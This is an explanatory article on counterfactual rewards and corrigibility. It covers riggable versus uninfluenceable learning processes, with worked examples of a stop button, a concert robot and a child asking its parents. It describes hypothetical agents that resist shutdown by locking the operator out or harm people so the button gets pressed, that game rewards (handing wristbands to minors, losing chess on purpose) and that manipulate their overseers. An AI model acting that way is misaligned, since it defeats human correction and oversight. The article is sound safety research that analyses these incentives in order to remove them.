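# Counterfactual rewards and human control of AI agents through events the agent could influence

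## How can an agent's reward depend on an event that people control?

A counterfactual reward is a rule that scores an AI agent based partly on what would have happened under different circumstances. AI safety researchers devised such rewards to let people change an agent's goal while it runs, without giving the agent a reason to interfere with the change. In the usual example, the agent should pursue one goal, often just a safe shutdown, if an operator presses a button, and continue with another if nobody does.

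This problem is part of the study of corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its makers step in to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist.

Designers want a switch of this kind because they expect to get the goal wrong at first. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares writing a reward to writing the scoring rules of a game. The designer starts with a simple proxy for what the user wants, watches the agent find some easy behaviour that scores well but misses the point, and then refines the proxy. Keeping a person in the loop lets this refinement continue while the agent is working. But the person's feedback then affects the agent's score, which gives the agent one more thing to optimise.

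An agent with a fixed goal will tend to resist correction. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of an agent built to make paperclips. Even without a drive for survival, this agent has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Adding a shutdown routine to its code doesn't help much if the agent can edit that code, because the routine also reduces the number of paperclips it makes. The entry therefore considers making the switch part of the goal, so that the agent scores well by shutting down after the switch is pressed. This gives the agent a reason to keep the routine, but it also creates a new problem.

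### Histories, policies and rewards

The agent and its environment interact for n rounds. In each round, the agent performs an action and the environment returns an observation. A history is the record of actions and observations so far, and a complete history is the record after all n rounds.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the odds of each action, for every history. For example, a policy might be to go to bed if the dishes are clean and to toss a coin for who washes them if they are dirty. Because a policy also covers histories that never occur, it makes sense to ask what would have happened under a policy that the agent is not following.

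A reward function gives one number to each complete history, as a judge gives one mark to a gymnast's whole routine. Many systems that learn from rewards receive them step by step instead. Armstrong and colleagues use the end-of-history version because it makes their results easier to see, and they note that the results apply to the step-by-step kind as well. The environment supplies the odds of each observation and the policy supplies the odds of each action, so multiplying along the record gives the probability of any complete history h_n. The value of a policy π is the average reward to which it leads:

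V(R, π) = Σ P(h_n | π) · R(h_n)

The sum runs over all complete histories. The agents in this literature follow whichever policy has the highest value. Saying that such an agent has a motive to do something means only that policies that include the act have a higher value than policies that leave it out, and implies nothing about wishes or feelings.

### Events that the agent can rig

An event X is something that may happen along the way: the operator presses the button, or a parcel arrives broken. Its indicator, I_X, gives for each complete history the probability that X happened, in the light of everything in that history. Mostly this is 1 or 0, because the record settles the matter. But if the log shows that the courier dropped the parcel and nobody has opened it yet, 0.3 might be a fair figure, and for a fair coin that landed out of sight the figure is 1/2. Averaging the indicator in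 the same way as the reward gives the probability of X under a policy:

P(X | π) = Σ P(h_n | π) · I_X(h_n)

An event is riggable if its probability depends on the agent's choice of policy, and unriggable if no policy changes it. For the host of a garden party, rain is unriggable. Whether the guests report a pleasant afternoon is riggable, since the host can pour more wine or ask only those who stayed late. A policy covers the whole interaction, so an event is riggable from the start even if the agent can affect it only near the end.

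In the post *Reward function learning: the value function*, a pair of levers determines whether a household robot's job is cooking or washing. The robot can push the levers itself, so "the lever stands at cooking" is a riggable event. In the sequel, *Reward function learning: the learning process*, an owner replaces the levers. The owner has already chosen cooking or washing and will tell the robot if asked. The robot can learn this choice but cannot change it, so "the owner wants cooking" is unriggable. The earlier post compares unriggable and riggable learning to a read-only list of instructions and a list that the agent can also write on, and warns that the first easily turns into the second as an agent becomes more powerful.

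Decisions that people take while the agent is running mostly fall on the wrong side of this line. As *Reward function learning: the learning process* observes, anything that involves human feedback is generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. A button press is no exception. The agent could hide the evidence that would have prompted the press or, more crudely, lock the door. Riggability concerns what the agent could do, so a machine that has never tried to sway its operator still faces a riggable button. (Older texts have "biasable" for the same idea, and researchers also apply "riggable" to whole procedures by which an agent learns its reward function.)

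### A switch inside the reward

Let R_1 be the reward function meant to apply if X happens and R_0 the one meant to apply if it does not. The obvious way to join them is a compound reward, a sum in which each reward function carries the indicator of its own event as a weight:

R = I_X R_1 + (1 − I_X) R_0

If the operator pressed the button in a given history, I_X is 1 and the second term is zero, so only R_1 counts; otherwise only R_0 counts. Soares and colleagues start from the same construction, with a shutdown goal in place of one reward and the programmers' ordinary goal in place of the other.

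The value of a policy splits along the same line. Write p for the probability of X under the policy, V_1 for the average of R_1 over the courses of events in which X happens, and V_0 for the average of R_0 over the rest. Then

V = p · V_1 + (1 − p) · V_0

Suppose an action raises p by δ without changing V_1 or V_0. The value then changes by δ(V_1 − V_0). Whenever the agent can expect more reward under one goal than the other, it gains by making the event more likely to select that goal, and it will give up some reward to do so.

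Soares and colleagues prove this in a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets a reward c for shutting down after a press. If c is below some threshold, the agent prefers an action that makes a press less likely but serves its ordinary goal less well. If c is above another threshold, it prefers an action that makes a press more likely, though this too serves its ordinary goal less well.

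In an invented example, the ordinary goal is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. A manoeuvre can cut that chance to one in ten, but it lowers the goal's worth to 9. If c is the reward when the button is pressed, plain behaviour is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c and the manoeuvre is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so the manoeuvre is worth more whenever c is below 7.75. A manoeuvre that instead raises the chance of a press to nine in ten, with the same loss, is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is more than plain behaviour whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that wants the button pressed but cannot reach it might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it.

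When c is between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent gains nothing from either manoeuvre. In a model this small, the designer can find such a value by setting c to the most that the ordinary goal could yield. In general, though, the designer cannot foresee the agent's best policies and so cannot scale the two goals to be equally attractive, an objection raised on Arbital. Methods that compute a balancing reward as events unfold have their own difficulties.

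An unriggable event removes this motive. No policy can change p, so δ is zero and the agent cannot exploit a gap between V_1 and V_0, however wide. Consider a garden robot that should bring in the laundry if it rains and water the beds if it does not. One task may give far more reward than the other, but the robot cannot control the rain to get more reward. It may well watch the sky, as its owner would want. The compound reward is thus safe only when X is unriggable or the two goals happen to be worth the same. Even when X is unriggable, an agent that learns its reward may be able to change which circumstances go together with X without changing X's overall probability.

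An agent can rig an event just by not asking a question. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is evenly split on whether it is right to bake cakes or to kill people. It can produce one cake or three deaths. It can ask for clarification first, and it has worked out from earlier observations that the answer would be "cake". Let X be the event that cake is right, with R_1 counting cakes and R_0 counting deaths. If the agent asks, I_X becomes 1, and it scores 1 by baking a cake. If it does not ask, I_X stays at 1/2, and it scores half of 3, or 1.5, by killing three people, so it chooses not to ask. The agent has not deceived anyone or blocked anything, but X is still riggable because the average of I_X is 1 under one policy and 1/2 under the other.

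### The robot at the concert

In one example from the research on these rewards, a robot runs the entrance and the bar at a concert. At the entrance, it decides whether to give each attendee a wristband, which should mark adults. Later, it decides whether to serve that person a drink.

Half the attendees are adults. The robot sees only whether someone looks adult or under age, and looks are right two times in three. It can give a wristband, withhold it, or ask for ID. Asking always leads to the correct wristband decision, but the robot loses 1 for it. Human staff then check 1 percent of attendees. If they find a minor with a wristband or an adult without one, they correct the mistake and the robot loses 1. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband, loses 1 for serving a drink to someone without one, and gets 0 for serving no drink.

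The bar reward has the compound form, where X is the event "this attendee has a wristband". R_1 gives a reward of 1 for a drink, and R_0 gives -1. The wristband is meant to convey a judgement about age from the entrance to the bar, and the staff vouch for it.

Each half of the reward works by itself. If only the entrance counted, giving a wristband to someone who looks under age would reduce the robot's reward by 0.0067 on average (a two-thirds chance that the person is a minor, times the 1 percent chance of a check). Withholding it would reduce the reward by 0.0033 on average and asking for ID would reduce it by 1, so the robot would withhold the wristband. For someone who looks adult, the first two figures are swapped, so the robot would give the wristband. If only the bar counted, and the robot had no control over wristbands, it would serve exactly those who wear one.

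Added together, the two halves produce a different robot. Take again an attendee who looks under age:

- Giving a wristband goes wrong only if the person is a minor and the staff check, which has a probability of 1/150. The robot then loses 1 and has no customer at the bar. In the other 149 cases out of 150 it serves a drink and gains 1. The average is 148/150, or about 0.987.
- Withholding the wristband usually brings nothing. With a probability of 1/300 the person is an adult whom the staff check. The robot then loses 1, the adult receives a wristband after all, and the robot earns the 1 back at the bar. The average is exactly 0.
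- Asking for ID costs 1 for certain and leads to a paying drink one time in three, which makes about −0.667.

The same calculation for people who look adult gives the second column.

| Action at the entrance | Attendee looks under age | Attendee looks adult |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for ID | −0.667 | −0.333 |

*Average reward over both stages if the robot then serves exactly those with wristbands. Own arithmetic from the model's probabilities.*

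The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband and serves a drink to everyone who still has one at the bar. This earns it a reward of 0.99 per attendee, while the designer's intended policy of giving wristbands only to people who look adult would earn about 0.497. Under the robot's policy, 99 percent of minors get a drink, compared with 33 percent under the intended policy.

The obvious remedy is stricter supervision, and the model gives a rough estimate of how strict it would have to be. With the fine at 1, the staff would have to check more than three in four attendees before the robot stopped gaining by giving wristbands to young-looking attendees. With checks at 1 percent, the fine would have to exceed 249 before the robot started asking young-looking attendees for ID. That might be enough for a concert, but a higher fine also raises what the robot would gain by dodging the staff, if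 the model gave it any means of doing so. Soares and colleagues object to penalties in general on similar grounds. A penalty for deception leaves the underlying motive in place, so a capable agent has reason to search for ways of influencing people that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They would prefer a design in which the agent never starts that search.

### Two separate demands

At the bar, the robot follows the wristbands correctly, and when the staff take one away it stops serving that person. It fails earlier, at the entrance, where it decides who will have a wristband. A designer who wants people to steer an agent through an event needs the agent to have no motive to change the event, while the event still determines what the agent does.

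Either demand is easy to meet alone. The plain compound reward meets the second, that pressing the button changes the agent's goal, as the concert robot shows. To meet the first, a designer could disconnect the button and let a coin toss in a sealed room choose between R_1 and R_0. The agent's goal would then give it no reason to interfere with the button, but pressing the button would no longer change that goal. Soares and colleagues list the two demands separately, requiring that the reward favour shutdown after a press and that it not favour either preventing or causing the press. Arbital also lists a requirement that the agent keep the switch working when it modifies itself, which does not follow from the other two.

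Repaired versions of the concert robot replace the actual wristband in the bar reward with something the robot cannot alter, such as whether the attendee would have had a wristband under some fixed policy, or what staff find in the rare cases when they check. The robot then gains nothing at the bar by giving wristbands to minors. The designer's choice of replacement determines whether the robot still stops serving an attendee when staff remove their wristband.

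## When can an agent rig or influence what it learns about its goal?

A button press has two outcomes, but an agent that learns its goal from people may draw on many answers, corrections and demonstrations, and may have many candidate goals. Armstrong and colleagues therefore apply the idea of rigging to the whole rule for inferring a goal from the agent's history, which they call a learning process, ρ. For each complete history h_n, ρ gives the probability P(R | h_n, ρ) that a candidate reward function R is the right one.

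This definition includes many processes that nobody would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a blog post introducing the paper, describes an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. The AI could ask someone. If death is easier to supply, it could also write "death" on the ground and treat the writing as the answer. Both count as learning processes under the formal definition, so distinguishing them requires a further criterion.

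With two candidates, a learning process is the compound reward under another name, and P(R_1 | h_n, ρ) is just the indicator I_X(h_n). Weighting each candidate by its probability and adding them up gives the expected reward function:

e_ρ(h_n) = Σ P(R | h_n, ρ) · R

For example, an even mixture of R_1 and R_0 is a reward function that gives each complete history the mean of its scores under R_1 and R_0. The agent's score for h_n is the reward that e_ρ(h_n) gives to h_n. Two learning processes with the same e_ρ therefore lead to the same behaviour.

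### Learning as finding out a fact

The agent starts out unsure which environment, μ, it is in, so it is also unsure how likely each observation is. Its prior, ξ, gives a probability for each environment, and it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

Ideally, the environment alone would determine the right reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, P(R | η, μ), such that for every complete history

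P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h_n, ξ)

where the sum runs over the environments. Such an agent works out from its record which environment it is probably in, and reads the goal off from that. Its actions affect how much it finds out, but they have no effect on what there is to find.

Unriggability is a weaker property and concerns only averages. A learning process is unriggable if, from every possible history h_m onwards, the sum

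Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) · e_ρ(h_n)

comes out the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

An uninfluenceable process always passes this test. The agent's beliefs about the environment may change with new observations, but their average over its possible observations equals its current beliefs, whatever it plans to do. If e_η(μ) is the expected reward function in environment μ, the sum therefore reduces to Σ P(μ | h_m, ξ) · e_η(μ), which does not depend on π.

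If all policies agree on the sum, it also makes sense to speak of the expected reward function part-way through, e_ρ(h_m), as the value on which they agree. Let the agent now take any action a and observe o. "Take a, then carry on somehow" is one of the policies that agree, so averaging over the possible observations must give back the value from before the action:

e_ρ(h_m) = Σ P(o | h_m a, ξ) · e_ρ(h_m a o)

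Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair casino. Whichever bet the gambler picks, the expected amount after the bet equals the amount before it. Similarly, a single answer may change the agent's goal completely, but the agent cannot pick a question whose answer will, on average, move the goal in the direction it wants.

The household robot with the levers has a learning process that lacks this property. *Reward function learning: the learning process* shows that the robot's best plan is to cook two pizzas, walk over to the lever, push it to "cooking" and stop. The walk produces nothing and only makes the pizzas it has already cooked count. An agent with an unriggable process has no reason to make such trips, because on average nothing it does later can change how much its past work is worth.

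### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the definite answer the parent gives. Let X be the event that the parent says "banker". If X happens, the banker's reward function, R_1, applies and is worth 10. If the parent says "doctor", the doctor's reward function, R_0, applies and is worth 1. The example assumes that bankers get their rewards more easily.

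The four possible worlds are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. Only the probabilities of these worlds change, while the child's rule stays the same.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree (BB and DD, 1/2 each) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
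| The answers are independent, at even odds (1/4 for each world) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" (BD for certain) | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. The rule η assigns R_1 to BB and R_0 to DD. When the mother says "banker", the child knows the world is BB, and the formula correctly gives R_1 with certainty.

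If the answers are independent, the expected reward function is (R_1 + R_0)/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But no rule η can produce it. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and R_1 is certain. Two probabilities can average 1 only if both are 1, so η must assign R_1 to BD. If the father says "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and R_0 is certain, so η must assign R_0 to BD, which contradicts the first case. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines which career is right.

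If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child isn't learning anything by asking. It chooses its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother because that gives it a reward of 10 instead of 1.

The mother says "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD) and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB), so the process is unriggable exactly when BD and DB are equally likely. Independence alone would not guarantee this. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), a later post about the same family, notes that this balance is fragile, since the child might come across a parent's diary. In an invented example, the father's diary is equally likely to show that he will say "banker" with probability 0.8 or with probability 0.2, while the mother stays at even odds. A child who reads the diary first can ask the father if it shows 0.8 and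 the mother if it shows 0.2. The child then hears "banker" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, against 0.5 without the diary. Because the diary was within reach, the process was riggable from the start. If the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, the diary would have shifted both probabilities equally, and the child could not have used it to make "banker" more likely.

Whether an agent can influence what it learns about its goal depends on its abilities as much as its beliefs. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018) describes a bot that earns reward for letting users into the private parts of a forum if they know the password. The learning process is uninfluenceable even if the bot seeks out users and asks them for the password. But if the bot can also tell users things, it can earn more reward by giving them the password while supposedly asking for it. Armstrong and colleagues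 use this example to show how small a change can make a process open to manipulation. A designer who has certified a learning rule for one agent therefore needs to check it again before using it in a more capable one.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent that cannot shift the odds of its goals may still gain by interfering. Armstrong and colleagues show this with an agent about to play chess. A fair coin decides its side. After heads it plays white, and its reward is 1 if white wins. After tails it plays black, and its reward function is the reverse of white's. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it plays after each result, so that after heads it would play white with black's reward.

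The agent has a one-half probability of ending up with white's reward function whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

Suppose, using invented figures and ignoring draws, that the agent wins 60 percent of its games when it tries to win and loses 99 percent when it tries to lose. In the formula V = p · V_1 + (1 − p) · V_0, let R_1 be white's reward function. Without the swap, the agent always plays the side that its reward favours, so V_1 and V_0 are both 0.6. With the swap, it always plays the opposite side, so both are 0.99, while p stays at 1/2. The gain comes entirely from V_1 and V_0, which unriggability doesn't limit because it only fixes p. Limiting them would be unreasonable, because an agent that honestly gets better at chess raises them too.

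An agent can also save time by exploiting a learning process that is unriggable but can still be influenced. In *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an agent can wait for a person to confirm the right reward function or immediately pick one at random, and the two candidates are equally likely either way. If the learning process accepts both routes, it is unriggable, but an agent in a hurry will pick at random and never get the person's answer. If the process counts only the person's answer, picking at random has no effect on the goal and the process is uninfluenceable. *Reward function learning: the learning process* gives a similar example, in which a robot can take its instructions from an adult or from an infant who answers at random. The odds of each answer are the same whichever of them it asks, so the robot will ask the infant if the infant is nearer.

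### Theorem 4 and the worlds it adds

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two properties are nearly equivalent, which is surprising given the chess agent. Their Theorem 4 shows that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, with its own set of environments and its own prior, that gives every observation the same probability and has the same expected reward function after every complete history.

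The parents with independent answers make a good test because no rule η worked for them when η had to assign one of the two careers to BD. The theorem also allows η to assign other reward functions, including mixtures with negative weights.

| World | Reward function assigned by the new rule | Its worth, with R_1 = 10 and R_0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_1 − 1/2 R_0 | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 1/2 R_1 + 1/2 R_0 | 5.5 |
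| DD | 3/2 R_0 − 1/2 R_1 | −3.5 |

When the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely. Half of the BB entry plus half of the BD entry is

1/2 (3/2 R_1 − 1/2 R_0) + 1/2 (1/2 R_1 + 1/2 R_0) = R_1

which is what the original rule gives. In numbers, the mean of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. When she says "doctor", DB and DD are equally likely, the same sum gives R_0, and the mean of 5.5 and −3.5 is 1. The father's two answers work out in the same way. All four histories have the expected reward function that they had before, and the goal now depends on the world alone.

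To calculate the weights, we start with the reward function expected before any answer, (R_1 + R_0)/2. An answer of "banker" moves this by (R_1 − R_0)/2, and an answer of "doctor" moves it by the opposite amount. For each world, we add the movements that both parents' answers would cause, including the answer of the parent the child does not ask. In BB the two movements reinforce each other, giving weights of 3/2 on R_1 and −1/2 on R_0, and in BD and DB they cancel. When the child asks only the mother, the sum still includes the father's contribution, but the child does not know his answer, and the martingale property makes the average of that unknown movement zero. A riggable process would fail at this step because it lacks the martingale property.

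The solution is not unique, since assigning 2R_1 to BB, 2R_0 to DD and zero to the two mixed worlds also works. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes another alternative, in which a ghost with an opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks and speaks through them. There are then only two worlds, one for each opinion, and the child hears each answer with the same probability as before.

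The recipe sometimes requires worlds that cannot exist. Armstrong and colleagues consider parents who write down their answers beforehand. The child picks a parent and then sees both answers, though only the chosen parent's answer counts. The child then knows exactly which of the four worlds it is in, so the world BD would again have to stand for two careers. The proof avoids this by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice of parent changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets probability 1/16, and the odd effects cancel out, so the child's predictions are the same as before.

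The same recipe covers the chess agent. Two letters describe each world: how the coin lands if the agent leaves its goal alone, and how it lands if the agent swaps. With an ordinary coin these are the same, so the only worlds are HH and TT, and HH would have to stand for white's reward function without the swap and black's with it. The recipe adds HT and TH, in which swapping changes how the coin lands, and gives each of the four worlds a probability of 1/4. The goal formally becomes a fact about the environment when HH and TT are assigned the even mixture of R_0 and R_1, HT is assigned 3/2 R_1 − 1/2 R_0, and TH is assigned 3/2 R_0 − 1/2 R_1. If the agent leaves its goal alone and sees heads, the world is HH or HT, and the average is R_1. If it swaps and sees heads, the world is HH or TH, and the average is R_0.

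The new process has the same expected reward function as the old one after every history, so the agent's best policy is still to swap and then lose at chess. The "fact" that fixes the goal is partly about coins whose outcomes depend on the agent's choice, which no designer had in mind. Uninfluenceability protects people only if the facts that determine the goal are the ones they care about and the environments are ones they take seriously, and Theorem 4 doesn't guarantee either condition.

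A more useful test is to give the agent extra information. According to *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a process is uninfluenceable if it is unriggable and remains so when the agent learns further truths. The chess process fails this test, because an agent that learns before the flip that the coin will land heads can choose its reward function outright by swapping or not swapping. The ghost passes, because the child would learn equally much about both parents' answers from the diary.

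### Giving up reward under every goal

Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour than choosing the easier goal. In a variant of the earlier example, the child still knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| Action | Score under R_1 (banker) | Score under R_0 (doctor) | Reward function that the child ends up with |
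|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_1 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_0 |

The child would score one point more by asking the father, whichever career is right. It still asks the mother, because asking her earns 9 as a banker, while asking the father would earn 1 as a doctor. It would ask the mother even if the penalty for doing so were higher, as long as it was below 9. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty when some other policy is sure to do better under every candidate reward function, as is the case here.

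Their Proposition 6 rules this out for unriggable processes. With two candidates the proof is short. Suppose that the agent's best policy, π*, sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy, π. Under R_1, the worst possible score of π is then higher than the best possible score of π*, so there is room for a threshold g_1 between them. Choose g_0 between the scores under R_0 in the same way. Whatever mixture of R_1 and R_0 the agent ends up with, π scores more than the same mixture of g_1 and g_0, and π* scores less. Let p be the expected probability of R_1. Averaging over all histories gives

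V(π) > p · g_1 + (1 − p) · g_0 > V(π*)

But π* was supposed to be the best policy, so the supposition was false.

The proof relies on p being the same for both policies, which unriggability guarantees. For the child, thresholds of 9.5 and 0.5 would work. Asking the father makes p zero, and the resulting 1 is above 0.5. Asking the mother makes p one, and the resulting 9 is below 9.5. Because p differs between the two policies, the thresholds don't prevent 9 from exceeding 1.

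By Theorem 7, a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, so that any mixture of the old functions becomes the same mixture of the new ones.

One direction follows from Proposition 6, because an unriggable process stays unriggable under any relabelling. For the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues construct a relabelling. If a process is riggable, there is a last point in some history at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. Every relabelled function gives 0 to histories that do not pass through this choice. Each also gives a constant score to everything that follows a, and one point more to everything that follows a′. The constant can differ between functions. It is 1 for the goal that the agent expects after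 a, and −1 for the goal that it expects after a′. The agent therefore scores 1 under the first goal if it chooses a, and −1 + 1 = 0 under the second if it chooses a′. So it chooses a, although every relabelled function would have given it one point more for a′. The child's table has the same structure, with 9 and 10 in one column and 0 and 1 in the other.

Theorem 7 does not imply that every riggable agent wastes reward in this way, since without the penalty the child asks the mother and gives nothing up. The theorem concerns the structure of the learning process, and the amount of harm depends on the reward functions used in it. But designers let an agent learn its goal because they cannot specify the right reward function in advance, so they can hardly count on the rewards being harmless. The lever robot wastes reward even without relabelling, because its trip to the lever leaves it worse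 off, for both cooking and washing, than a plan that skips the trip.

### What an uninfluenceable goal can still reward

Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, posted a critique of the paper in the comments under *Learning and manipulating learning*. He agreed about the pitfalls and liked the attempt to define provable safety properties, but thought this approach was most likely a dead end. His main example is a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. If the learning process gives this function probability 1 whatever happens, no action can change that, so the process is unriggable and also meets the definition of uninfluenceable. The agent still has a strong motive to drug its teacher into smiling.

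The example is correct, and it shows that both properties are narrow. They limit the agent's influence over which reward function is right, but they don't restrict what that function rewards, which can include changes to the teacher's mind. Holtman suggested adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. *Reward function learning: the learning process* had already acknowledged this general limitation in 2018. A rule that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is the rule "learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite". Holtman still considered uninfluenceability desirable. His example shows that it does not guarantee safety, but leaves open whether a safe agent needs it.

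Holtman also worried about designers who get the property by adjusting the agent's prior. If people's feedback can be influenced, a prior that excludes this makes odd assumptions about the world, and the agent may act unsafely or wastefully. He said he had looked for a small example but not found a satisfying one. The example of the child and its parents comes close. If the child believes that its parents always agree, the process is formally uninfluenceable. But if they in fact disagree, the child will ask whichever parent is nearer and never suspect that the choice mattered. The impossible worlds of Theorem 4 don't have this drawback, since the new prior leaves every prediction unchanged.

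*Learning and manipulating learning* gives another reason not to trust the label. Its cake-or-death AI meets two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and adopting the answer is a proper learning process, even though the guard may be the liar. Working out which guard is truthful and then adopting that guard's answer is riggable, even though it sounds much better. If death is easier to supply, the AI can stop investigating just before it is sure whom to believe, much as the agent in the earlier cake example gained by not asking. It can also take control of the truthful guard first and force the answer "death".

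A more basic difficulty is that an uninfluenceable learning process needs a fact for the agent to find, and there may be no such fact about people's preferences. In the discussion under *Reward function learning: the learning process*, the post's author observed that when an AI asks people what they want, it learns about their preferences, they learn about their own preferences, and they form new ones. He saw no clean way to separate these effects, and no clear line between manipulating people and helping them make up their minds. His correspondent thought the AI need not forecast the new preferences, because it could act on its best current guess and stay open to whatever changes people make. Under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter thought that everyday wishes, such as having a pleasant time and keeping control of one's AI systems, plausibly exist before the agent starts work,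 while views about the far future emerge only through reflection. Another replied that values must already be implicit in the workings of the brain, or nobody would have reason to care where the reflection led.

Armstrong and colleagues base the agent's goal on what the original learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed some fixed policy. They use this construction to supply the missing fact about the goal, without trying to settle what people really want.

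## How does a reward based on what would have happened remove the motive to interfere?

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can read the note but cannot change what the person wrote then. If it must maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the note itself. A third instruction is to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but that note is not evidence of what a person would have written with the agent off, so the process is uninfluenceable again.

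The first instruction requires people to settle the goal before the agent starts, whereas the third lets the goal depend on a decision they would only have made later, provided the agent can estimate that decision.

### Replacing the event with its counterfactual

Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, turns the third instruction into a formula called the policy counterfactual. The formula replaces a riggable event X in the compound reward, such as a press of the stop button, with an unriggable event Y. The designer has to supply a model of the world and a default policy, π_0, which the agent follows in the imagined course of events.

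In the model, the world begins in some starting state s, which includes facts that the agent does not know, such as whether the operator is worried. The first step is to work out, for each starting state, how likely X would be if the agent followed the default policy from there:

I_X(π_0, s) = Σ P(h_n | s, π_0) · I_X(h_n)

The sum runs over all complete histories. The agent cannot see the starting state, but its observations are evidence about it. The second step therefore averages over what the agent now believes:

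I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) · I_X(π_0, s)

This sum runs over the starting states. I_Y(h) is the probability, in the light of history h, that X would have happened under the default policy. The last step is to use it as the weight:

R = I_Y R_1 + (1 − I_Y) R_0

In an invented example, an operator is equally likely to be worried or content. The default policy is for the agent to do nothing, in which case a worried operator presses the stop button with probability 0.9 and a content one with probability 0.1. R_1 gives 10 for shutting down and 0 for continuing to work, while R_0 gives 12 for continuing to work and 0 for shutting down. The agent could lock the door to keep the operator from reaching the button. It could also read the operator's notes first, which would move its belief that the operator is worried from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability.

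| What the agent does | Plain compound reward | Policy counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Locks the door | 12 | 6 |
| Reads the notes, then locks the door | 12 | 8.14 |
| Leaves the door open and waits to see whether the operator presses | 11 | 9.02 |

*Expected reward if the agent then makes the better choice between shutting down and working on. Invented figures.*

With the plain compound reward, the agent locks the door to ensure that the easier goal applies. With the policy counterfactual, locking the door leaves I_Y at 0.5, since a locked door gives no evidence about the operator's mood, and the agent must choose between half of 10 and half of 12. Reading the notes helps the agent, because I_Y moves to 0.74 or 0.26 and the agent can choose its goal accordingly. The mean of these values is still 0.5, so reading the notes does not favour either goal. Leaving the door open helps the agent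 more, because the press or its absence is the best available evidence of the operator's mood.

The figure of 9.02 depends on how much the model's starting state includes. After a press, the agent is 90 percent sure that the operator is worried, so I_Y is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is less than 1, even though the agent followed the default policy and the operator pressed the button, because the starting state records only the operator's mood and the calculation treats the rest of the decision as chance. Armstrong allows the designer to replace the model with an equivalent one, meaning one that gives every history the same probability under every policy. In one such model, the starting state also determines whether this operator will press the button if left alone. If the agent does nothing and the operator presses, I_Y is then exactly 1, and leaving the door open is worth 11. Both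 models predict the same observations and make Y unriggable, but the agent reacts more strongly to a real press under the second.

### Why no policy can shift the weight

Theorem 7 of Armstrong's paper states that Y is unriggable. To prove it, take any history h and any policy π that the agent might follow from there. The expected final value of the weight is

Σ P(h_n | h, π) · I_Y(h_n)

Putting in the definition of I_Y and changing the order of the sums gives

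Σ I_X(π_0, s) · [ Σ P(s | h_n) · P(h_n | h, π) ]

where the outer sum runs over starting states and the inner one over complete histories. The inner sum is the average of the agent's future beliefs about s. By the law of total probability, this average is P(s | h, π). But the agent's choice of what to do next cannot change how the world began, and it is no evidence about it either, so P(s | h, π) is just P(s | h). The whole expression becomes

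Σ I_X(π_0, s) · P(s | h) = I_Y(h)

The formula no longer depends on the policy π, only on π_0, which the designer chose in advance. I_Y is an average of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1 and is a proper indicator. In the formula V = p · V_1 + (1 − p) · V_0 for the value of a policy, p is now the probability of Y, and the agent cannot raise its reward by changing p.

Y is also uninfluenceable, which is the stronger property. Each starting state has its own value of I_X(π_0, s), and the agent can learn which starting state it is in but cannot change it.

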